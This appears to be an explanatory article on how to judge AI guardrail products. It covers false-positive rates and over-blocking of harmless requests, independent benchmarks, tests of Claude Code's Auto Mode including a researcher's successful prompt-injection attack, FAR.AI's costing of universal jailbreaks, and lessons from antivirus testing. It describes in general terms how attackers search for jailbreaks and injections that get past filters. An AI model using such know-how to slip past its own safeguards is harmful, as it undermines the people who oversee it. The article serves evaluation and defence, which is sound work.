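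They must then correct for the uneven sampling. They checked a quarter of the requests near the threshold, so each of the 10 attacks they found there represents four. That gives an estimate of 40 missed attacks and a catch rate of 96%, close to the true 95%. Without the correction, they would extrapolate from 10 attacks in 10,000 checked requests to 989 missed attacks that day, and put the catch rate at 49%.

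Even the corrected estimate is less certain than it looks. If reviewers find no attacks in a sample of 5,000 low-scoring requests, the whole group could still contain about 580 attacks, and the catch rate would then be only about 60%. Reviewers could choose some of their sample with a second detector that works differently, because it may give high scores to attacks that the guardrail scored low. They would still need a random sample of the rest, in case both detectors miss the same attacks.

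### When low precision is acceptable

A vendor could fairly reply that a precision of 8.7% is no reason to reject a guardrail, because the decision depends on how much the false alarms cost compared with the attacks it stops. The worked example has about 10.5 false alarms for every attack caught. If stopping an attack saves $1,000 and annoying a customer with a false alarm costs $1, the guardrail is an excellent purchase, since it saves $1,000 for about every $10.50 that false alarms cost.

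Anthropic's weapons guardrail depends on false alarms in its first stage doing little harm. That stage is a check that takes very little computing and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a slower, more accurate classifier. The whole system flags only 0.05% of traffic, so the classifier clears more than 99 out of 100 of the exchanges it receives. Users don't get a refusal in those cases, and Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds roughly 1% to the computing required.

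The first stage also helps the classifier by raising the base rate of attacks. If it passes on 5.5% of traffic, including nearly all the attacks, attacks are about 18 times as common in the traffic that reaches the classifier, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1 in 55. This works only if the two stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from the first-stage method correlated less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other.

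False alarms also cause fairly little disruption in Claude Code. When the guardrail blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. If the agent is still stuck after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

Alerts are much more expensive when people have to read them. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 10,940 daily alerts in the worked example, the company would need about 114 full-time reviewers. Most companies would hire far fewer, and those reviewers would learn that more than nine in ten alerts are false. Ignoring alarms makes a detector useless, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out, but acting on every one is costly. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative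 to both.

The model would have refused some of the caught attacks even without the guardrail. If it would have refused nine out of ten, the guardrail in the example prevents 95 successful attacks a day instead of 950. It then raises about 105 false alarms for each successful attack it prevents, so it is worth using only if a successful attack does more than about 105 times as much harm as a false alarm.

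The base rate can change which settings are best. Fomin gave a language model four sets of instructions for detecting prompt injections. The most cautious instructions caught 11% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. The most aggressive caught 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%. On an evenly split test, the aggressive instructions look far better, because they catch 82 more attacks per 100 and add only 17.5 false alarms per 100 harmless prompts. But if 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, they add about 213 false alarms for each extra attack caught. A bank whose agent can transfer money might accept that if customers only had to confirm the flagged transfers, but a shop whose chatbot answers delivery questions would turn away nearly one in five ordinary customers.

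## Do the figures hold up when outsiders test the products?

Some of the figures hold up. In independent tests, several products catch more than 90% of openly harmful requests and rarely flag ordinary ones. Results get much worse when harmless text looks like an attack, and worse still when an attacker can keep trying until something works. A particular vendor's claim is harder to check because vendors seldom publish the product version and settings they tested.

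### Who the outsiders are

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, which the researchers believe is the largest comparison so far. Some are specialised guardrails, and others are general-purpose models that the researchers asked for a verdict. None of the three researchers sells guardrails, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) tested seven tools at the University of Edinburgh.

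In their survey, Wang and colleagues also tested 13 guardrail set-ups against nine kinds of jailbreak. Several of the researchers had earlier built SelfDefend, one of the guardrails in the test. Its two versions ranked third and eighth overall, so there is no sign that they favoured it much.

GuardBench, which Bassani and Sanchez published in 2024, combines 40 existing safety datasets. Waibl and colleagues point out that it is too old to cover today's guardrails, and it doesn't measure cost or speed. Unit 42 has compared cloud providers' guardrails, but it belongs to Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that gains when buyers distrust the filters that come with their cloud service. Its results therefore call for the same caution as GuardionAI's or Alice's, even if its own product isn't in the table. The conflict of interest is plainer in the AI Guardrails Index, for which Guardrails AI,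 a guardrail vendor, compared 24 systems and listed its own products at the top of most categories.

### Clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests

The simplest test in Waibl and colleagues' benchmark has 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. They wrote some, took others from public datasets and generated the rest with a language model. Two of the researchers approved every request, and the team deliberately left out borderline cases. The second column of results comes from a harder test of about 19,000 prompts, most of which disguise a request as a jailbreak.

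| System | Plain requests: caught / false positives | Jailbreak prompts: caught / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 94.9% / 0.0% | Not tested |
| Ministral 3B (general-purpose) | 92.9% / 1.7% | 74.4% / 29.3% |
| Lakera Guard, default settings | 89.6% / 20.3% | 95.3% / 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (general-purpose) | 89.5% / 0.3% | 90.5% / 15.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (general-purpose) | 74.0% / 0.0% | 77.7% / 14.4% |
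| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% / 2.0% | Not tested |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard did best on plain requests. It caught only about a third of the attacks Young wrote for his study of new prompts, so its 94.9% score mostly shows that it recognises undisguised harm. It flagged none of the harmless requests, but there were only 300 of them, so its true false-positive rate could be up to 1%.

The results also depend on settings and instructions. Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or "controversial". The table uses its strict mode, which counts "controversial" as harmful. Without that, its catch rate would fall to 82.3%. The general-purpose models all got the same one-line instruction, which suited some better than others. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 10 points more accurate with longer instructions.

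An early run of this benchmark also shows that independent testers can make the same mistakes as vendors. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, caught 97% of the harmful content, far more than any other system. The researchers suspected this was because they had used a modified Mistral model to write part of the test. After they had a model that wasn't being tested reword those 380 prompts, Ministral's score fell to 94%, and no other score changed much.

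This test leaves out borderline requests, such as a nurse asking about a lethal dose, and real traffic contains many of them. It also doesn't include multi-turn conversations, agent tasks or real customer traffic. The labels are weaker in the companion test of model answers, where one researcher read 200 of the 1,000 harmful answers and nobody read the rest.

### Harmless requests that look like attacks

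The false-positive rates in the jailbreak column are alarming, but they depend on how the requests are labeled. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request as harmless even when it is disguised as a jailbreak, so blocking a disguised question about gardening counts as a false positive. Some customers would want the product to block that question, since ordinary people have little reason to disguise it.

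Lakera Guard's 81.9% therefore mostly means that it reacts to a prompt's form as well as to what the prompt asks for. The other specialised jailbreak detectors do the same, and each flagged more than 25% of the disguised harmless requests on average. The test also includes only 1,945 harmless prompts, and they are less varied than they look because a large share of them disguise the same sentence.

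Specialised products did much better against prompt injection. PIGuard, a free detector, caught 92.1% of the attacks in two public datasets and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless texts. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% and wrongly flagged 14.4%. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%, but the researchers had asked those models to look for harmful requests, and a prompt injection doesn't have to contain one.

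Palit and Woods concentrated on attacks against particular applications, including a banking assistant and a translation tool. In the summer of 2024 they found 13 security tools for language models, four open-source and nine proprietary. They tested all four open-source tools but only three of the proprietary ones, because most vendors didn't respond or wouldn't give access. The results may make the market look better than it is, since a vendor with a weak product has more reason to ignore a request for access.

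They put together 379 attacks and 121 harmless prompts, 30 of which imitate the style of an attack. They ran these prompts once on their own and once with the application's standing instructions in front, and then repeated the test on a public dataset from the company deepset. The table has the catch rate and false-positive rate of four of the tools:

| Tool | Prompt alone | With the application's instructions | deepset's public dataset |
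|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% / 5.7% | 70.9% / 14.0% | 70.7% / 0.7% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% / 6.6% | 48.0% / 7.4% | 38.9% / 0% |
| Protect AI's LLM Guard | 60.4% / 12.3% | 56.2% / 36.3% | 41.4% / 1.0% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30.0% / 8.2% | 31.9% / 9.9% | 44.4% / 7.2% |

These catch rates are all far below what vendors advertise. All four tools raised fewer false alarms on the public dataset. Palit and Woods suggest that the dataset's attacks are simpler, and that some vendors may have trained their tools on it.

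The middle column shows that LLM Guard flagged three times as many harmless prompts when it also received the application's instructions, a source of error that no vendor mentions in its claims. A vendor that tests prompts alone will get a different false-positive rate from a customer who sends the guardrail both the prompts and the instructions.

Small differences in the table mean little. Lakera's 5.7% and Azure's 6.6% differ by one false alarm, seven versus eight out of 121 harmless prompts. The mix of attacks matters far more. Without the application's instructions, Lakera Guard missed 22% of the attacks from one automated tool and 86% of those from another. Palit and Woods acknowledge that they took their attacks from other researchers' work and don't know whether real attackers use similar ones.

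### Vendors' claims beside outside results

Lakera advertises a false-positive rate of 0.16%, while Waibl and colleagues measured 20.3% on plain harmless requests. The two figures can't be compared properly because the outside test used the default settings, while Lakera doesn't publish the version or settings behind its figure. A buyer can conclude only that Lakera Guard, with its default settings, may flag far more harmless requests than advertised.

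These tests also can't show whether Lakera Guard has improved, because Palit and Woods tested the 2024 product, while Waibl and colleagues tested a later one on different prompts.

Downloadable models are easier to match, because the version with a given name normally stays the same. Meta chose the threshold for Prompt Guard 2 so that the model flagged 1% of the harmless texts in a private benchmark. In the outside test, Prompt Guard 2 flagged more than 25% of the disguised harmless requests on average, though only because of the prompts that repeat one sentence. For two of the 13 techniques, it also caught fewer than 7% of the attacks. Meta's figure can still be correct for its own benchmark, but it doesn't carry over to the outside test.

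### When the attacker chooses the cases

All the catch rates so far come from fixed lists of attacks. A 99% catch rate on such a list means a 1% risk that the next attack gets through only if that attack is a random draw from the same list. Attackers choose their attacks, and if they know of one that works, they will use it every time.

An attacker may not need long to find an attack that gets through. If a guardrail misses 1% of the attacks an attacker can think of, and the attacker tries different ones without learning from the failures, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. An attacker who learns from each refusal will usually need fewer. After the first success, the attacker can reuse what worked, so the catch rate against this attacker can drop from 99% to almost nothing even though the guardrail hasn't changed.

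Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Six of their nine kinds of jailbreak gave each guardrail a prepared set of prompts. The other three adapted as they went along:

| Attack | Success without a guardrail | Success with a guardrail, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack (fixed conversations) | 22.7% | 10.7% to 89.3% |
| TAP (adaptive) | 13% | 3% to 17% |
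| LLM-Fuzzer (adaptive) | 49% | 0% to 50% |
| X-Teaming (adaptive, over several turns) | 91% | 64% to 97% |

Eleven of the 13 guardrail set-ups let more than 90% of X-Teaming attacks succeed, so they made practically no difference. But two of the guardrails stopped LLM-Fuzzer completely. Adaptive attacks vary in strength, so a vendor that claims to have resisted them should say which ones and how many attempts each attack was allowed.

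The same experiment shows that strong protection can come with frequent false alarms. One version of SelfDefend flagged 22.1% of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. WildGuard flagged more than 10% when given only the user's prompt, but less than 5% when also given the answer. The experiment did not include any commercial cloud service, and both models that the guardrails protected are old and small. It also relied on a language model to judge which attacks had succeeded.

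There is still a reasonable case for fixed lists. Many attackers are lazy, and Palit and Woods cite research finding that most real attacks on machine learning systems are primitive. Most jailbreaks tried on a public chatbot will be copied from the internet. A fixed list is a fair test of protection against those, as long as the vendor hasn't trained the product on it, but it can't show how well the product will withstand a motivated attacker.

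### Auto Mode in August 2026

Two results for Auto Mode, Anthropic's guardrail for Claude Code, appeared within three weeks of each other in August 2026.

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it would make Auto Mode the default for most individual and team customers, and published the results of a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers prepared 72 scenarios in which material the agent reads contains a prompt injection, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode. Against the comparable mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 5.83% succeeded.

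On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Auto Mode with Opus 5. He tried three variants five times each, and each succeeded in 60 to 80% of its runs, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three, three and four successes out of five.

Both results can be right. Trajectory Labs measured how often a set of 72 prepared attacks worked, and Rehberger found an attack outside that set that worked in three of five runs. Such a small sample is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, but even 15% would be serious, because an attacker can repeat the attack. Rehberger called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

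The commissioned test had some strengths. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand, and it named the software versions in its announcement. According to the announcement, Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were therefore new to every model in the comparison, but nobody had adapted them to Auto Mode or the models it protected.

The 720 attempts also weren't independent, because they were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. If they had all been independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. Treating only the 72 scenarios as independent raises it to about 4%. Both bounds apply only to attacks drawn in the same way as these 72, and Rehberger's attack wasn't drawn that way.

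The 0% is also weak evidence of how well Auto Mode works, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly every attack in this test without it. When Trajectory Labs switched off Auto Mode and all other permission checks, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against these models. If that average covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. The Next Web reports that, by his account, the company described Auto Mode as a convenience feature that relies on a best-effort classifier. Anthropic's August announcement had already warned that Auto Mode doesn't eliminate risk, and recommended that people still review high-stakes changes. That caveat is fair, but readers who remember only the "0%" figure will miss it.

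Other tests of Auto Mode have produced different figures. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among the ordinary ones that Claude Code asked them to approve. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and Auto Mode stopped 89% of the same ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the outside stress test that found a miss rate of 81%, used tasks that deliberately left unclear how much the agent was allowed to do.

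| Test of Auto Mode | Cases | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions that went too far | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic, study with paid testers | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate* | 142 actions that it should have stopped | 81% |
| Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | 72 scenarios, ten runs each | 0% |
| Rehberger | 3 variants of an attack, five runs each | 60–80% |

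The last two rows count attacks that succeeded against the whole system, while the others count the guardrail's own misses. The versions tested also differ. Even so, a vendor could truthfully advertise a miss rate of 0%, 11% or 17% for this one product, and a competitor could quote 81% just as truthfully.

A smaller test in the same announcement comes closer to how attackers behave. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of those that worked. Anthropic strengthened the guardrail, and Apollo retested it on attacks it had not shared. Auto Mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

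Anthropic never saw the second set, so the improvement can't come just from memorising particular attacks. But the test was a single round over two weeks, and a real attacker would now look for whatever the stronger version misses.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

Since a determined attacker may eventually get through, some testers measure how much effort that takes. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports that testers needed about five hours of work to get one model to answer requests about biological misuse. The speaker says that every safeguard can still be broken, and attributes the recent improvement more to companies' investment in safeguards than to more capable models.

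FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, expresses the effort needed to jailbreak a model in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four leading models with any safeguards their developers had added. They combined 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced tester put together 500 more by hand. They tried the attacks on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these areas.

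| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average spending per jailbreak found, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The difference between the models is enormous, and it is hard to see how any flaw in the method could explain it. The dollar amounts are much less solid. The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on testing Grok divided by the number of jailbreaks that it found, but an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what it would cost to find the first:

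cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

Their imaginary attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than 4 succeed. The attacker then tests the remaining candidates on about 100 requests to check that they are universal. Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, one candidate in ten passes the first check, and one in 50 is universal. Each candidate then takes about 17.5 attempts on average (8, plus a tenth of another 95), so the search costs 0.02 × 17.5 × 50, or $17.50. The real formula also raises the estimate if the successful attacks are mostly variations on one idea.

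A universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini by this method. In biology, the testers found none for either model. An attacker who skips the first check and puts every candidate through the full test would pay roughly five to ten times as much. The models rank in the same order whichever method the researchers use, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices.

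For the models without a universal jailbreak, the researchers use the rule of three: if none of *n* candidates works, an attacker would have to try at least about *n*/3 of them on average. They convert this into a minimum average cost of about $14,200. If the average were exactly that, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of paying less. The minimum is the same for Claude, for GPT, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it can't show which is safest.

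Independent testers can also overstate their results, as FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), does in one place. It says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every area. But FAR.AI's report found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology, and most of those from the random search worked in only one area.

A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and people checked 600 of its verdicts. It counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the models are probably somewhat easier to break than the table indicates. These error rates were 2.9% and 28.5% before a blind second review of the 84 cases in which the judge and the first human checker disagreed. That review couldn't catch mistakes that both had made.

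The price doesn't include the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, which an ordinary attacker doesn't have. More importantly, the researchers left out adaptive attacks because they would have cost too much at this scale. They acknowledge that such attacks work best against the strongest safeguards, so they didn't test Claude and GPT with the kind of attack most likely to succeed against them. The announcement likewise calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

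The dollar figure also doesn't measure false alarms, so a buyer would still need the model's false-positive rate. And the cost can drop suddenly once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, because other attackers no longer have to pay to find one.

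## What has security product testing learned about independence?

Academics, non-profits and individual researchers have run most of the outside tests of guardrails so far. Commercial laboratories are only now starting to test them, but have tested antivirus software for decades. Antivirus vendors have argued with the laboratories throughout about who picks the samples, who pays and who may withdraw, and guardrail vendors are about to have the same arguments.

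### Vendors who bring their own samples

In the early years of antivirus software, buyers often had little evidence beyond a vendor's own demonstration. Virus Bulletin started as a magazine in 1989 and introduced its VB100 award in 1998. Laboratories such as AV-Comparatives later turned testing into a business. AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-June 2026* covers 16 vendors and includes tests for false alarms.

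Some vendors still gave demonstrations, though. In April 2017, Ars Technica reported on an engineer who had compared antivirus products for a large company the previous November. One vendor, Cylance, provided 48 files for the test. Its product flagged all 48, while competing products missed some. The engineer examined the files and found that seven weren't malware.

A competitor that flagged only the 41 real malware samples would have scored 85% in this test, despite classifying every file correctly. Cylance's perfect score would have included false alarms on the seven harmless files.

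In its defence, Cylance said it ran known malware through packing tools, which change how a file looks, because attackers do the same. Testing this is reasonable, but packing can break a program, so somebody has to check that each altered file still does damage. A vendor whose product flags the whole set has little reason to check. The dispute went beyond those 48 files. Rivals complained that Cylance made its product hard for outsiders to test, while Cylance objected to tests that rivals had paid for.

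The obvious remedy is to let a laboratory that sells none of the products choose the samples, though laboratories can also make mistakes. In February 2017, CrowdStrike tried and failed to get a court to stop NSS Labs, a laboratory in Texas, from publishing a test of its product. NSS Labs (2017) released results for 13 vendors on February 14, rating nine "Recommended" and two "Caution". When the two companies settled in 2019, NSS Labs disowned its CrowdStrike result and acknowledged that it had tested the product without properly turning on its prevention features. The best argument for letting vendors comment before a laboratory publishes is that they can quickly spot this kind of error.

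### What the industry's rules require

Vendors and testers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008, and it adopted a testing protocol ten years later. A laboratory that follows the protocol signs a list of promises. They appear in SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a plan for testing guardrails:

- The laboratory gives public notice on AMTSO's website before the test begins.
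- It treats all products fairly and equally, and tells participants about any known imbalance in the design.
- It discloses who funded the test and any material conflict of interest.
- It may charge vendors for taking part, but it can't charge them extra merely for being test subjects under the standard.

SecureIQLab wrote its plan using AMTSO's template, which also has sections on the schedule, how vendors can give feedback on the set-up, and how they can dispute results.

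These rules govern how a tester behaves. They don't certify the products, and they don't certify that the attacks are realistic, that the labels are right or that there are enough harmless cases to support a low false-positive rate. The laboratory vouches for its own compliance, to the best of its "knowledge and belief", and a small mistake suggests that checking is limited. The attestation in SecureIQLab's guardrail plan carries the test number TP158, which SecureIQLab uses on its website for a test of cloud firewalls. AMTSO's public register entry for the guardrail test, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), has the number TP193. The mistake is harmless, but a vendor that advertises an "AMTSO-compliant" test is describing the test's paperwork, not its accuracy.

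Vendors belong to AMTSO, so the companies under test help write the testing standard. In 2018, NSS Labs sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, ESET and Symantec, alleging that vendors were using the standard to shut out laboratories that wouldn't follow it. NSS Labs later dropped the case.

Giving vendors advance notice of a test is also a compromise. It lets them prepare their products for the test, but without it they can't point out a faulty set-up before it distorts the results.

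### How one test produced both 100% and 31%

MITRE, the non-profit whose attack scenarios VectorCertain borrowed, for years ran the best-regarded test of business security software. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's staff imitate real hacking groups inside a test network and record what each product detects and blocks. MITRE doesn't rank the products, so vendors produce their own rankings.

The round published in December 2025 imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. CrowdStrike (2025) announced 100% detection, 100% protection and zero false positives. VectorCertain, which hadn't taken part, announced that CrowdStrike and one other vendor had tied for first place in the same round by blocking 31% of attacks.

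Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, a commentary from a research firm that advises buyers, describes seven protection tests. One contained only harmless activity. MITRE dropped another, in which the attacker tampers with the systems that manage logins, because it was too difficult to tell the attack from an administrator's ordinary work. That left five attacks. According to Cynet, one of the participants, a test counts as blocked if the product stops the attack at any point, even at the last action. A vendor whose product stopped all five attacks, however late, could therefore claim 100%.

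VectorCertain counted the separate actions within each attack, using results from before the vendors had changed any settings. Suppose an attack has ten actions. A product that blocks the first one ends the attack, so the other nine never happen. It has stopped 100% of attacks but blocked only 10% of actions. A product that lets nine actions through and blocks the tenth gets the same two scores, although the attacker got nearly everything done. MITRE's results include a breakdown that distinguishes the two products by separating blocks at the point of entry from blocks after harm may have begun.

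VectorCertain describes the other 69% of actions as having "executed without being stopped". Some of them may never have executed, because one well-placed block could leave an attacker with nothing further to try. In the test on Amazon's cloud, four vendors tied for the best result by VectorCertain's count, each blocking one action out of 13 (7.7%). But CrowdStrike says its product ended that attack by locking out the stolen credentials and shutting down the server the attacker had started.

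This can't explain one result in VectorCertain's count. Five of the nine vendors it lists blocked nothing in the cloud test before they changed their settings. If that is right, customers who never change the settings have a problem that isn't visible in the "100%" figure. CrowdStrike's detection figure dates from after all the runs had finished, and its announcement doesn't make clear whether its protection figure does too. Cynet says it achieved all its results in the initial run.

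VectorCertain also reports that the whole industry blocked 0% of identity attacks. MITRE dropped that test, so the vendors have no results for it, and VectorCertain counted the missing results as zero. Its headline compares the 31% with SecureAgent's 100%, a score from tests that VectorCertain ran itself. CrowdStrike's reading is fairer, though it leaves out how far each attack got.

Claims of zero false positives need the same care. Cynet reports that the detection part of the round had 90 malicious actions and 17 harmless ones, and that it flagged none of the 17. Even if the 17 cases were independent, that result would be compatible with a false-positive rate of about 16%. Cynet's claim of "zero detection false positives" also leaves out the protection part, where Forrester lists Cynet as one of three vendors, with Cybereason and Sophos, that blocked harmless activity. Other vendors also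 qualify their claims. ESET claims exceptional protection in every attack emulation it "participated in", and a WatchGuard footnote limits a detection claim to the Windows scenario, after configuration changes.

### What Forrester warned about

A year earlier, Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* discussed the 2024 round and gave the warning about unrealistic settings that VectorCertain quoted. It says a vendor claiming 100% may also be showing only the results it likes or treating the exercise as a contest.

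It also argues that a perfect score may not be desirable, because many of the actions MITRE tests can be innocent. Opening a command shell, for example, is part of some attacks but also part of an administrator's routine work. MITRE itself used AppleScript, a tool that attackers misuse, to generate harmless background activity. A product that blocks every such action will do well against the attacks but make the customer's computers unusable.

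MITRE also gave vendors a day between the detection runs to change their settings and try again. This helps vendors improve their products, but for a buyer, the score from the first run is a better guide to how the product will perform against an unannounced attack.

MITRE tried to expose over-sensitive settings by publishing the number of alerts. Forrester found that in the 2025 round, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised a handful of alerts per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds, although many of those had low or medium priority. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) credits both CrowdStrike and Sophos with 100% detection, so the same score can mean very different amounts of work for the customer.

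### Why vendors left

MITRE's evaluations are voluntary. Techzine counts 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks skipped the 2025 round. SC Media reports that they withdrew because taking part required too many resources. According to VectorCertain, SentinelOne also called the evaluations "PR-driven".

When vendors leave a test, the average score can rise even if no product improves. Suppose six vendors score 95% and twelve score 40%, for an average of 58%. If the twelve leave, the average rises to 95%. According to Techzine, about two-thirds of participants in 2024 detected less than half of what MITRE tested. A year later the average was close to 100%. Some of the vendors that stayed surely improved their products, but nobody can tell how much of the rise that explains.

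Preparation may explain some of it too. MITRE announces in advance which groups it will imitate, so Techzine calls the evaluation an open-book test. In 2024, some vendors came up with settings that suited MITRE's criteria but would have given a real security team far too many alerts.

MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, sees getting vendors to prepare as partly the purpose of the tests. He told Infosecurity Magazine in 2025 that each test should be harder than the last, so that vendors upgrade their products before it and again after the results. He conceded that MITRE sometimes misjudges the difficulty. MITRE's other reply, given by Trifiletti in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, is that participation naturally varies with vendors' priorities. For 2026, MITRE invited vendors and other contributors to help shape the exercises, objectives and metrics. That may well bring some vendors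 back, but it also gives the companies being tested more say in what the test measures.

Field Effect (2026) announced in May that it would take part in MITRE's 2026 round. VectorCertain has enrolled SecureAgent, which would get its first MITRE results. The round's results don't appear to be out as of early December.

*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom have meanwhile signed up for PIVOT, a rival test by the British laboratory SE Labs. SE Labs began attacking the products in July 2026 and planned to finish in October, with results due in January 2027. PIVOT follows each attack from start to finish and separates products that stopped it before serious harm from those that detected it but let it continue, so buyers who have the results won't need to choose between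 the 100% and 31% figures.

### The first laboratory tests of guardrails

Two laboratories in Austin, Texas, announced guardrail tests in the spring of 2026. SecureIQLab planned to start in April. It considered 18 products, including Google's Model Armor, Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS and Lakera, which Check Point now owns, but none from AWS or Microsoft.

The plan has 32 scenarios. Twenty-four involve attacks or other unwanted behaviour, such as prompt injections hidden in documents, leaks of personal data and invented citations. The other eight check for false positives with harmless requests that look suspicious because they involve, for example, a security course that discusses jailbreaks, an order number that resembles a password or a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card. SecureIQLab counts it as a problem if the guardrail blocks, rewrites or redacts such a request, or refers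 it to someone else. This rule closes the loophole that made CASCADE's false-positive rate look so low.

SecureIQLab tests products on the settings their vendors recommend, without custom tuning, and discloses any exceptions. This is clearly better than allowing a day for changes, as MITRE does, at least for a buyer who wants to know how the product performs out of the box.

The scoring is harder to interpret. A product gets 100% for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without a useful log, 25% for only logging it, and nothing for doing neither. If all attacks have equal weight, a product could score 75% by blocking every attack and logging none, or by blocking and logging three-quarters of them and doing neither for the rest. A buyer who mainly wants to stop attacks would much prefer the first product. The published scale also covers only what happens to threats, so it isn't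 clear how a false alarm lowers the score. The plan doesn't give the number of harmless requests behind the eight scenarios either, so nobody can calculate a confidence bound.

#### Leaving the test

SecureIQLab accepts three reasons for opting out, and a bad score isn't one of them: the product is outside the scope of the test, it isn't generally available yet, or SecureIQLab decides that publishing the result wouldn't serve the public interest. But vendors can opt out until the end of the dispute phase, by which time they have seen their preliminary results, and the third reason is vague enough to worry about. A vendor that leaves late appears in the report as "Tested, not published", so readers at least know that a result exists, which they wouldn't if a vendor quietly dropped a test of its own.

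SecureIQLab gives vendors two weeks to dispute their results and requires them to supply evidence. It retests when it finds a configuration error, applies any scoring change to every vendor, and makes the final decision.

AMTSO's register lists July 20, 2026 as the publication date. SecureIQLab had set that date in March and allowed for delays, and it doesn't appear to have published any results by early December. A delay could have many innocent causes, such as giving vendors time to fix newly found flaws. For now, though, a vendor can advertise only that it took part, and buyers can't tell from that how well its product did.

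#### NSS Labs returns

NSS Labs shut down in October 2020 and has since reopened. In April, NSS Labs (2026) published its method for testing guardrails, and it took comments from vendors and buyers until May 15. The method covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data leaks, agents' use of tools, and speed. NSS Labs plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations without showing vendors all the test cases in advance. The number of distinct attacks would be a more useful figure, since variations on one attack aren't independent cases.

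NSS Labs tests each product only on the features its vendor has publicly documented. This is fair to a vendor that sells a good prompt filter and never claimed to protect agents. But two products with the same score may have faced different tests, and a vendor could avoid being tested on a weak feature by not documenting it. NSS Labs plans to report which features each product supports, so buyers should read that list before comparing scores. It doesn't appear to have published guardrail results yet.

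| | SecureIQLab | NSS Labs |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | 32 scenarios, 8 of them for false positives | Eight areas, with hundreds of thousands of attack variations |
| What vendors know beforehand | The list of scenarios | Not the full test cases |
| Which features count | Those within the scope of the plan | Those the vendor has documented |
| Outside involvement | Describes the test as self-funded; vendors can buy marketing rights | Keysight is lead partner; vendors commented on the draft |

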